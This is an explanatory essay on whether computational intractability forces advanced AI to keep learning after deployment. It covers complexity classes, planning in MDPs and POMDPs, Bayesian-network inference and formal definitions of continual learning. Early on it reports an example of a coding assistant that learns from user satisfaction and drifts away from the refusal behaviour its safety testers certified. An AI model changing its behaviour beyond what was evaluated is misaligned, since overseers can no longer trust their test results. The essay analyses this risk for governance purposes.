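# Does computational intractability guarantee that advanced AI must keep learning after deployment?

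## The argument from intractability and the ideas it uses

A problem is computationally intractable when no program can solve every case of it in a reasonable amount of time. Computer scientists have proved intractability results about planning under uncertainty and about working out from partial evidence what is going on in the environment, both of which any capable artificial agent has to do. Many of these results depend on an assumption that nobody has yet proved. Some people argue from them that nobody can compute the best behaviour beforehand, so no system can be complete when it is deployed, and an advanced one will have to keep learning for as long as people use it.

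The conclusion matters because of how developers test AI. During training, a learning procedure adjusts a system's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Deployment is the period afterwards, when the system does its real job. Developers of large language models usually train the model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it, according to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026). Because the weights are frozen, a government institute that checks the model for dangerous abilities examines the same model that the public will use.

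A system that keeps adjusting its weights in use can come to behave differently from the version that was tested. The Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that passes a test for refusing to write malware. After release, some users push back on its refusals, and many of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant learns from whether users are satisfied, so it gradually refuses less. Six months later, the test report no longer describes how it behaves. If advanced AI has to learn after release, the system that acts will differ from the one the testers examined.

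### A robot and its plant

Suppose a robot maintains an industrial plant with n components, each either working or failed. The components form a ring, and each depends on its upstream neighbour, so failures tend to spread. Once an hour the robot can repair one component or do nothing, which gives it n + 1 possible actions. The owner earns a fixed sum for every working component. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) uses a problem with the same structure, in which a system administrator reboots computers in a network. That problem has since become a standard benchmark, and *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses it with ten machines.

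A state of the plant is a complete list of which components are on and which are off. One component has two states, and each additional component doubles the count, so a plant with n = 40 components has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion.

A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state. The most direct way to store one is a table with a row for every state. At n = 40 there are 41 possible actions, so each row needs six bits and the whole table takes up about 825 gigabytes, which fits on a large disk. At n = 100 the table has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, too many for any disk to hold. Someone also has to work out the right action for each row.

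### Running time and hard problems

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and its running time is the number of steps it takes, as a function of the size of the input. Complexity theorists care mostly about how that number grows. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the gap between good and bad growth to the difference between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds the number of steps. It is exponential if n sits in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. For a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the two compare like this:

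| Components (n) | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 1.6 microseconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps with the right-hand column, because a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more components in the same time. Theorists therefore call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial. Aaronson admits that this convention is rough. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless, while one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but would often be fine. Still, theorists have grown comfortable with the convention because whether an algorithm is polynomial has so often matched whether it is fast in practice.

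Theorists usually quote an algorithm's worst-case running time, which is the longest it takes on any input of a given size. A maintenance planner might finish within a second on 999 plants out of a thousand and still have a very long worst-case running time because of one plant with awkward connections. Standard hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is both fast and correct on every input, but they don't establish which inputs are hard or how often those inputs occur in practice.

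Theorists put a problem in the class P if some polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of it, and in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where a grid can be painful to fill in but takes seconds to check. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but no known method finds such a list significantly faster than trying all the groups.

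These problems are linked by reductions. A reduction is a fast translation of any case of problem A into a case of problem B whose answer gives the answer to the original case. A fast method for B then yields a fast method for A, so if A is hard, B must be hard too. The usual starting point is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. To show that plant maintenance is hard, a theorist might take an arbitrary formula and quickly design a plant whose best repair plan reveals whether the formula can be made true. SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every problem in NP reduces to it. Tens of thousands of other problems are also NP-complete, including Fortnow's search for friends. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms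 for them all, and P would equal NP.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but as of early December 2026 the question is open. Hardness results for NP-complete problems therefore depend on an unproven assumption. According to Basu and Sabin, Aaronson wrote in late November that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far" off. A week later, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he did not expect to live to see one "by man or machine". He also pointed out that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about.

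For years theorists also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has now been refuted. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions on at most three variables each, and says that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI announced a refutation at almost the same time. Neither result puts 3-SAT in P, and neither changes much in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer's memory can hold an input that large. But the refutations do affect what we can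 conclude from calling a problem "intractable". The term means only that no polynomial-time algorithm handles every case, which doesn't guarantee the running times in the right-hand column of the table.

Planning also involves the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Since a program can reuse memory, a modest amount can support an enormously long computation. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a program can try the candidate solutions one after another in the same space. PSPACE also contains problems for which nobody knows any short solution to check, such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. A winning strategy needs a reply to every move the opponent might make, much as an agent's plan in an uncertain world needs a response to each thing that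 might happen. A result that rests on P ≠ PSPACE needs a weaker assumption than one that rests on P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE.

### Planning and inference in the plant

The standard model of the robot's problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of moving from any state to any other after a given action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In one version of the network problem that Guestrin and colleagues study, a working machine with a working neighbour upstream is still working at the next step with probability 0.95. If the neighbour is down, that probability drops to 0.475. A failed machine recovers without a reboot with probability below 0.05, and a reboot always succeeds.

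Exact planning means finding the policy that earns the most in the long run, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. That is harder than it sounds even in a small corner of the plant. Suppose components 7 and 8 are both off. Repairing 8 first protects 9, which depends on it, but 8 may well fail again while 7 is down. Repairing 7 first gives 8 a sound neighbour and leaves 9 exposed for another hour. Which order is better can depend on the rest of the ring. The general solution assigns to each state x a value V*(x), the most that the robot can expect to earn from there on, and these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

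$$V^*(x) = \max_a \Big[ R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, V^*(x') \Big]$$

Here R is the immediate reward, P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from state x to state x′, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. Once these values are known, the best policy is to take the maximizing action in every state. But the usual exact methods store one value for each state, so for forty components they must compute 1.1 trillion values that all depend on one another.

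The description of the plant is tiny by comparison. A component's next condition depends only on its own present condition, its upstream neighbour's, and whether the robot repairs it. Eight probabilities cover these cases for each component, so forty components need 320. A full list of transition probabilities for n = 40 would have about 5 × 10²⁵ entries, one for each action and each pair of states. Guestrin and colleagues call an MDP in the compact form a factored MDP. This matters for hardness because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the description. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is still exponential in the number of components.

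The compression uses a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow from each quantity to those it directly influences. Each node has a small table of probabilities given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from these tables gives the probability of any complete situation. The plant uses a dynamic Bayesian network, in which the arrows run from the components at one hour to the components at the next.

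So far the robot has seen every component, which is rarely possible with real machines. If it only hears alarms, which sometimes stay silent when they should sound and sometimes go off for no reason, it faces a partially observed MDP (POMDP). The right action now depends on earlier alarms and repairs as well as the latest alarm, so a policy has to give an action for each history instead of each state. The number of possible histories grows quickly. With a single alarm that either sounds or stays silent each hour, forty hours produce 2⁴⁰ possible records, the same 1.1 trillion as before, not counting the robot's own repairs.

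To use the alarms, the robot needs inference, which means calculating how probable something unseen is, given the sensor readings. For example, it could calculate how likely it is that component 7 has failed, given tonight's alarms.

$$P(x_7 = \text{off} \mid \text{alarms}) = \frac{\sum_{x \,:\, x_7 = \text{off}} P(x, \text{alarms})}{\sum_{x} P(x, \text{alarms})}$$

The sum in the denominator covers every state of the plant, and the sum in the numerator covers half of them. Computing these sums directly takes over a trillion additions to answer one question about one component. Cleverer methods exploit the layout of the network, but on some layouts they also need an enormous number of steps.

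### The argument in five steps

With these pieces the argument from intractability looks like this:

1. Exact planning and exact inference are intractable in the worlds that advanced AI acts in.
2. So no system is optimal when its makers deploy it.
3. A system that is not optimal does better if it goes on learning.
4. So advanced AI must go on learning.
5. So guarantees that anyone gives before deployment lapse.

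In the plant example, the argument is that the designers cannot compute the best repair policy for a few hundred components before they switch the robot on, so the policy they install is suboptimal in some situations. Every day the robot records which repairs held, and it could use those records to improve. A robot that improves earns more than one that doesn't, so a really advanced maintenance robot will keep improving. By autumn, it will therefore be following a different policy from the one a safety inspector certified in March.

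The steps are different kinds of claims. Step 1 combines a mathematical result about whole families of problems with a factual claim that the problems advanced AI faces are among the hard ones in those families. Step 2 starts from what no algorithm can do in every case and concludes that a particular system has failed to do it in its own case. Learning first appears in step 3, and it is not part of the definitions of P, NP or PSPACE. Step 5 assumes that a guarantee applies to one fixed policy, as the inspector's certificate does.

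Several people argue for something close to this from other premises. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, comes nearest to the whole argument. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. This covers more than algorithms that need too many resources to run, since a problem may also lack a clear definition, or the system may have no algorithm for it. *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving* treats computational complexity as part of a way of solving problems that assumes sufficient knowledge and resources, which Wang's definition of intelligence rules out. Wang states the last step of the argument in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a non-profit for AI safety research, concluding that "we cannot have AI with guaranteed safety or friendliness".

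Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton reach step 4 from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is always far larger than any agent in it can represent. This premise is about how much an agent can hold, not how long a calculation takes. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) build on that hypothesis and add that the world changes and that a reward signal keeps arriving after release. Their argument uses no hardness theorem. The five-step version isolates the part of these views that complexity theory might support on its own.

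### Three readings of "must"

Step 4 turns on the word "must", and people who accept the conclusion do not all mean the same thing by it.

"Guarantee" can mean logical necessity, so that an advanced AI that has stopped learning is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Wang holds something like this as a consequence of how he defines intelligence. In the exchange that Muehlhauser published, Wang grants that a system with fixed goals, knowledge and resources might come with guaranteed safety, but adds that it "won't be intelligent". If Wang is right, no regulator or cautious developer can have an advanced AI that stays as it was when tested.

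In a weaker sense, "must" means that learning is necessary for the best performance. A frozen robot can keep the plant running, but some robot that goes on learning would keep it running better. Behdin and colleagues use "must" in roughly this sense. They adopt a definition under which a problem calls for continual learning if "the best agents never stop learning". An owner can still choose less than the best. If the frozen robot keeps 97 per cent of the components working and the learning one 98, the owner of a plant that handles chlorine might gladly accept the lower figure for a certificate that stays valid. The owner therefore needs to know how much performance the frozen system loses, and worst-case theorems do not provide that figure.

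In the remaining, commercial sense, a company must let its systems learn to keep up with competitors that do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes why customers prefer such systems. If a coding assistant's training ended in January, its training data doesn't include a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake that its user has corrected a hundred times. Customers want the product that adapts, and the Initiative calls the resulting pressure "immense". This pressure doesn't depend on any theorem about intractability and would exist even if P equalled NP. It can make a developer abandon a frozen system that was good enough for the job. It does depend on what rivals do and what the law lets them sell, so a rule that bound every competitor could remove it.

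## What counts as learning after deployment

The word "learning" in step 4 needs as much care as "must". A maintenance robot that adjusts its weights every night is clearly learning. It is less clear whether a robot is learning if it only writes in a logbook, or if it reasons for ten minutes about a strange failure and then forgets the episode. The claim that advanced AI must keep learning could be false, true or trivial, depending on which of these count.

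### Agents that never settle

Behdin and colleagues take their definition from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023), which defines the phrase "never stop learning" mathematically. A history is the full record of an agent's actions and observations so far. An agent is a function λ that takes any history and returns a probability for each action. An agent is therefore a policy over histories, which is what the plant robot needed once alarms were its only information.

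The next ingredient is a set of base policies, which Abel and colleagues call a basis. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights could be a base policy. A learning rule picks a base policy after each history. One example is gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to improve a score. An agent is searching the basis if it behaves as if it were switching among base policies, whatever its internal machinery, and Abel and colleagues treat that search as the mark of learning.

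The search stops when the agent settles on one base policy for good. Formally, there is some possible history h and some base policy λ_B such that

$$\lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh') \quad \text{for every possible continuation } h'$$

An agent that searches the base set and never settles is a continual learning agent. An agent that would settle after even one possible history, however unlikely, does not qualify. A problem is a continual learning problem if all of its best agents are continual learning agents.

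Behdin and colleagues give the example of a maze whose walls and rewards are replaced with those of another maze, without warning, about once every thousand steps. The agent sees where it is but not which maze it is in. Each base policy is a fixed way of acting at each location, apart from some random moves. No base policy suits all the mazes, so the best agents keep switching between them, and a simple experiment in the paper supports this. By contrast, they point out that researchers have solved checkers, so learning can't improve the win rate of a program that already has the solution.

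### One behaviour, two verdicts

Whether an agent counts as learning depends on the base set. Suppose the plant robot has two repair rules. When components 7 and 8 are both off, rule A repairs 7 first and rule B repairs 8 first. The robot follows A on odd days and B on even days, forever. If the base set is {A, B}, the robot never settles on one policy, so it is a continual learner. If the base set also includes a third policy, C, which is "A on odd days, B on even days", then the robot has followed C since its first day and has never learned anything, even though it makes exactly the same repairs.

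The same trick can also make an agent that learns nothing count as one that never stops learning. Suppose a robot repairs component 1 every hour, whatever happens. Policy P repairs component 1 in odd hours and component 2 in even hours, and policy Q does the reverse. The robot acts as if it switched between P and Q every hour, so relative to {P, Q} it never stops learning. Abel and colleagues use a similar odd-and-even construction to prove that any agent can be described as a search in infinitely many ways. They also prove that adding the best agents to the base set almost always turns a continual learning problem into an ordinary one.

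The paper argues that its definition of learning isn't empty, even though it depends on a chosen base set. It conjectures that any definition of learning has to rest on some chosen reference point. In practice, designers can't choose the base set freely, because memory and computing budgets determine which network they can build, and the network fixes the base set. This seems right for a single network trained by gradient descent, where most people would pick the same base set. It is less convincing for an agent built around a language model, which has weights, a store of notes and a current conversation. Such an agent has several reasonable base sets, so the claim that it "must keep learning" is incomplete until someone specifies one.

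Abel and colleagues also mention a looser definition, in which an agent has settled once it stays close enough to one base policy, even if it never matches it exactly. If the robot repairs 7 first with a probability that drifts between 0.90 and 0.92 as evidence comes in, it is still learning after fifty years under the exact definition, but with a tolerance of 0.05 it settled long ago. The looser definition matters for the argument from intractability, which starts from the difficulty of finding an exact optimum. A system might never find the optimum and still stay close to one policy for its whole working life.

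### Five arrangements in use

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe learning in AI agents as a single update. In simpler notation than theirs:

$$(w_{\text{new}},\, m_{\text{new}}) = U(w, m, e)$$

Here w is the weights, m is whatever the system keeps outside them, such as notes or saved procedures, e is its latest experience, and U is the update procedure. Real systems differ in which of these change and who controls the change.

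**Weight updates during use.** Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Behdin and colleagues, its developer retrains it on users' reactions and releases a new version every one and a half to two hours. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders updates its estimates in real time from the results of its own matches. These changes last until later ones overwrite them. The developers choose the reward and the updating method, but users' actions determine the particular change. Engineers can compare two sets of weights number by number, but this reveals very little about how the behaviour has changed, so they have to test it. Lyft's team remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and the company ran extensive experiments before the global launch.

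Researchers have experimented with language models that update their weights in use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post from 2026, describes Titans, a Google design with a memory module that changes its weights when it receives surprising input. The largest experiment used a small model, with 760 million parameters, and no leading model updated its weights in use when the post appeared.

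A system with **written memory** keeps its weights frozen and writes notes that it can look up later. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own company's memory system on 97 simulated bank-service tasks. After each conversation, the agent found out whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". Over four rounds, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same model without the memory, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct solution after each failure. The rounds repeated the same tasks, so these figures partly measure how well the agent remembered answers it had already seen.

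The notes persist until something deletes them. The agent decides what to write, and an automatic process then filters, merges and prunes the notes and derives new ones, with no person involved. Anyone can read the notes, and a different model can use them. Mistral Large did better when it read notes from Claude Sonnet 5's work. Many researchers readily call this continual learning. Zhao and colleagues, for example, built a benchmark for continual learning and ran it on 17 systems, all with frozen weights.

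**In-context learning** lets a language model pick up a notation or a house style from a few examples in its input. The input might come from the user or from a web page the model opens, and whoever supplies it decides what the model adapts to. A person can read the input, but it is much harder to see what the model has learned from it. What the model learned is lost when the conversation ends, unless another part of the system saves it. The forum post compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient can follow a conversation but can't form new memories.

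In **run-time search**, the system spends extra computation on one problem by exploring possible moves or reasoning at length. It chooses what to explore, within a limit that its operator sets, and the operator can log the steps. If it keeps none of the results, it begins the next problem exactly as it began the last one, but if it saves a lesson, it has a written memory.

In **periodic retraining**, the developer gathers data, trains a new version, tests it and releases it in place of the old one. The new weights persist, and people decide when to make the change and can examine the new version before release. Tablan and colleagues count the need for new evaluation and safety checks among the drawbacks of every weight update. Cursor's two-hour cycle differs mainly in speed, although it leaves far less time for testing.

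The table shows how Abel and colleagues' definition classifies each arrangement under two possible base sets, assuming that the updates and notes never stop affecting behaviour.

| Arrangement | A base policy fixes the weights but lets notes change | A base policy fixes both weights and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates during use | Never settles | Never settles |
| Written memory | Settled | Never settles |
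| In-context learning, nothing saved | Settled | Settled |
| Run-time search, nothing saved | Settled | Settled |
| Periodic retraining | Settled until the next release | Settled until the next release |

### A fixed program that learns

Suppose the plant robot runs a short program that records how well each repair order worked over the last hundred repairs. The robot normally uses the order with the better record, but every tenth time it tries the other in case things have changed. In March it usually repairs component 7 first, and by October it usually repairs component 8 first, although nobody has edited the program.

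The robot's policy has changed if a policy is a rule that maps the state of the plant to an action. But it hasn't changed as a function of the robot's whole history, because anyone with a copy of the program in March could have worked out what the robot would do after any particular summer.

This is true of learning systems in general. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent by a finite set of internal states, a starting state, and fixed rules for updating the state and choosing an action. The internal state includes the weights, the memory and the learning procedure, so all learning is movement from one state to another. Any agent that doesn't draw random numbers fits this description.

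They also propose measuring convergence by the smallest number of internal states needed to reproduce everything the agent might do from now on. That number can never rise over time, and it can't fall below one, so it eventually stops changing. By this measure every bounded agent's behaviour converges, even that of a robot that revises its repair record forever. So an agent that has been proved to "converge" may still be adapting.

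Frozen language models are also fixed programs that learn. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights, and an inner loop, in which the finished model adapts to examples without changing its weights. In some cases the inner loop resembles a textbook algorithm. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites work in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained on simple line-fitting problems and learned to imitate gradient descent.

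Researchers dispute how far this carries over to real language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that such claims of equivalence are too strong, partly because the order of the examples matters to in-context learning. *Learning without training* (2025) describes a more basic doubt that the examples do more than help a model retrieve abilities it acquired in training. In one experiment, giving the examples random labels did surprisingly little harm, which is hard to explain if the model was learning from the labels. But the definition by Abel and colleagues depends only on behaviour, so this dispute doesn't affect how a model is classified under it.

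The fixed program is a problem for the argument from intractability. Even a robot with unlimited computing power and the best possible policy would respond to each alarm by recalculating the chance that component 7 had failed. If this counts as learning, advanced AI will certainly learn after deployment, but intractability isn't the reason, and a frozen system can do it too. A guarantee about a frozen system would still hold after the system responded to new evidence, although the guarantee would have to cover every history the system might encounter.

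Step 4 must therefore make a stronger claim for step 5 to follow. It must claim that an advanced system has to keep making lasting changes to its weights or stored memory, and that these changes can never diminish to the point where one policy describes the system well enough.

### Intelligence defined as adaptation

Wang's definition of intelligence, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, offers a much shorter route to step 4. Wang uses "insufficient" to mean that the system has limited processing power, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and must be done in time, and that those tasks can be about anything. Adaptation means that the system uses past experience to prepare for the future, within its own lifetime. An adjustment counts as adaptation even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. The opposite of intelligence is "having a constant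 and invariant ability", which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers.

Wang chose this definition because it fits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria that a working definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Defining AI by the problems it can solve meets these criteria poorly. If every problem counts, AI is another name for computer applications. If the definition covers only problems that humans alone can solve, each success removes a problem from the list. People also don't usually call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, even when this works perfectly.

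If we accept the definition, step 4 is true by logic alone, so it can't support a prediction about systems identified by what they can do. Suppose a frozen system runs a chemical plant better than any engineer and writes malware better than any criminal. Wang could say that it isn't intelligent, but it could still do both. To show that nobody can build such a system, we would need evidence about what frozen systems can achieve, which a definition doesn't provide. The definition also doesn't mention weights, so a model with frozen weights that keeps notes might well count as adapting.

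Wang makes one testable claim, that adaptive systems do better than fixed ones when the world changes, but not too fast. Wang argues that a fixed system is usually simpler and more efficient in a fairly static environment, and that nothing works in a completely unpredictable one. This claim is about performance, so it supports at most the weaker reading of "must". It also depends on how quickly the world changes, not on computational hardness.

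Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with scarce knowledge and resources is an important sign of intelligence, but they think Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. A "Fragile Genius" does something extraordinary but copes badly with uncertainty, like a brilliant composer who can't reliably get fed or dressed. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short of knowledge or resources. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarity of light and a running record of its own movements, and rarely if ever lacks what it needs to find its way. They suggest that the definition should give more weight to success at complex tasks.

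The bee is an imperfect example because it has to learn the landmarks around its hive. Wang had also said that the shortage applies to a system's overall situation, not to every task. Crosby and Shevlin answer that we can reasonably imagine a Resilient Expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. Such a system would be very close to the finished system that the argument from intractability rules out. But being able to imagine one doesn't show that anyone could carry out the computation needed to build it.

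## How hard exact planning and exact inference are

The mathematical part of step 1 is solid. Theorists have proved that many versions of exact planning and exact inference are hard, in a few cases without relying on any unproved assumption. The factual part, that the problems an advanced AI faces are among the hard ones, is weaker.

### Planning with nothing uncertain

Planning is hard even when the planner knows the starting state and what every action does, and nothing happens by chance. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied this case in worlds described by a list of conditions, each true or false. Each action, called an operator, has preconditions, which must hold for it to have any effect, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. Bylander proved that even deciding whether some sequence of operators reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete,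 which means that the problem is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE.

Exact planning is hard partly because plans can be very long. Suppose the plant has 40 switches in a row, all off. The robot can turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off again. Each move therefore adds 1 to the binary number the switches represent. Getting them all on takes 2⁴⁰ − 1 moves, or about 125 million years at one move an hour.

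Bylander's proof uses this freedom to encode a computer program as a planning problem. The conditions record the contents of each memory cell, the operators carry out the program's steps, and a plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. A fast general planner could therefore quickly predict the outcome of any program that uses a polynomial amount of memory, even one that runs for exponential time. The result holds for every kind of planner, including those that react moment by moment or reuse past cases.

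A planner can still answer the question with little memory, though it would take far too long to be practical. To find out whether the robot can reach the goal within 2⁴⁰ moves, it tries every possible halfway state and checks whether 2³⁹ moves are enough for each half. It splits those halves in the same way, reusing the same memory, so it never needs to hold more than a few dozen states at once.

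Very simple operators are enough to make planning this hard. The problem is still PSPACE-complete when no operator has more than two preconditions, all of them positive, and two postconditions. If operators can only make conditions true and never false, a plan never needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem becomes NP-complete. Bylander found polynomial algorithms for three narrower cases:

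- every operator has only positive preconditions and changes one condition;
- every operator has at most one precondition, and the number of goals is fixed;
- no operator has any preconditions.

The first case covers a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a classic exercise in restacking blocks on a table. A planner can always put every block on the table and build the goal stacks from the bottom up. But Bylander cites proofs that finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Step 1 is about the best plan, so a problem can satisfy it even when a working plan is easy to find.

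### Chance and missing observations

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) analyses the robot's problem when its description lists every state separately. If the robot can see the state, polynomial-time methods find the best policy. The problem is P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in P, so using many processors in parallel probably can't speed it up dramatically.

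If the robot sees only part of the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. If it sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier even though the robot has less information. A blind robot needs only a single list of actions, and a computer can quickly work out how well that list does on average. A robot that sees part of the state needs a response to every sequence of observations it might receive.

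The polynomial result for the fully observed plant assumes that the input lists every state, which for 40 components means 1.1 trillion entries. *The Size of MDP Factored Policies* (Liberatore, 2002) points out that some problems are polynomial when the input lists the states and PSPACE-hard when it describes them with variables. The process is the same in both cases, and the algorithm looks faster with the list only because running time is measured relative to the length of the input.

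The plant robot's problem is described compactly, using variables. For problems described this way, deciding whether a good enough policy exists is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of the description. Without that limit, it is EXP-complete, even if the robot sees everything. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Theorists have proved that P and EXP are different, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of the unlimited problem, even if P equals NP.

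In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) classified the difficulty of many such combinations of description and policy type. Some problems were easy enough to split among many processors, while others needed exponential memory. Planning is also harder when robots share the work. If two robots run the plant and each sees only part of it, planning for both is provably intractable even when the description lists the states and limits the number of steps.

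Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that, with partial observation and no end date, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, however long the algorithm runs. They adapted an earlier result about machines that read a string of letters and move at random between a finite number of states. That result showed that no algorithm can always tell whether some string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. If each letter is an action, the string is a plan. The same holds for partially observed processes with an infinite horizon, whether or not later rewards count for less.

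This theorem holds only for an infinite horizon. A robot that makes one decision an hour for thirty years makes about 263,000 decisions, and a program could in principle examine every plan of that length. The robot's planning problem is therefore decidable, but it is intractable because the program would never finish in practice.

### From a formula to a Bayesian network

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, by showing how to turn any logical formula into a network. A small example shows how this works. Suppose the plant has three valves, A, B and C, each open or shut, and take this formula:

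(A open or B open) and (A shut or C open) and (B shut or C shut)

To turn it into a network:

1. Give each valve a node with no incoming arrows and a probability of ½ of being open.
2. Give each of the three conditions a lamp, with arrows from the valves that it mentions. The lamp's table contains only zeros and ones, so that the lamp is lit exactly when the condition holds.
3. Add a node that is on when lamps 1 and 2 are both lit, and a final node that is on when that node is on and lamp 3 is lit.
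4. Ask for the probability that the final node is on.

The eight equally likely settings of the valves give this result:

| A | B | C | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Lamp 3 | Final node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut | shut | shut | dark | lit | lit | off |
| shut | shut | open | dark | lit | lit | off |
| shut | open | shut | lit | lit | lit | **on** |
| shut | open | open | lit | lit | dark | off |
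| open | shut | shut | lit | dark | lit | off |
| open | shut | open | lit | lit | lit | **on** |
| open | open | shut | lit | dark | lit | off |
| open | open | open | lit | lit | dark | off |

Two of the eight settings turn the final node on, so the probability that it is on is 0.25. Because this probability is above zero, some setting of the valves makes the formula true. If the formula also required A and B to be both open or both shut, neither of those two settings would make it true, and the probability would be zero. A program that computes this probability therefore solves satisfiability.

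The reduction works only if the translation is quick, so Step 3 combines the lamps two at a time. A single final node with arrows from m lamps would need a table with 2ᵐ rows, while each combining node needs only four. A formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions of three variables each becomes a network of 899 nodes, none with more than eight rows in its table. That network is easy to write down, but adding up all its cases directly means going through 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

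The probability also gives the number of settings that make the formula true, since 0.25 times the eight possible settings is 2. Exact inference is therefore at least as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Such counting problems form the class #P, and in 1996 Dan Roth showed that exact inference is as hard as any problem in it. Counting solutions seems harder than finding one, since finding one gives little information about how many others there are. The query also requires extreme precision. If a formula with 100 variables has one solution, the program must distinguish a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ from zero. These results don't settle whether a rough answer is easier to compute.

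A construction in Bylander's paper turns the same formula into a planning problem. For each valve, the planner can choose "open" if it hasn't chosen "shut", and vice versa. Once it has chosen a setting, it can tick off any condition that the setting satisfies, and the goal is to tick off all three. One six-step plan is to choose A shut, B open and C shut, and then tick off the three conditions. If the formula had no solution, no plan would reach the goal.

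### The assumptions in late 2026

These results differ in how much they take for granted:

| Exact problem | Difficulty | No fast general algorithm if |
|---|---|---|
| MDP, states listed | In P | (a fast one exists) |
| MDP, states given by variables, unlimited steps | EXP-complete | Proved outright |
| Deterministic planning, states given by variables | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| POMDP, states listed, limited steps | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
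| The same with no observations | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| POMDP, infinite horizon | Undecidable | Proved outright |
| Inference in a Bayesian network | #P-hard | P ≠ NP is enough |

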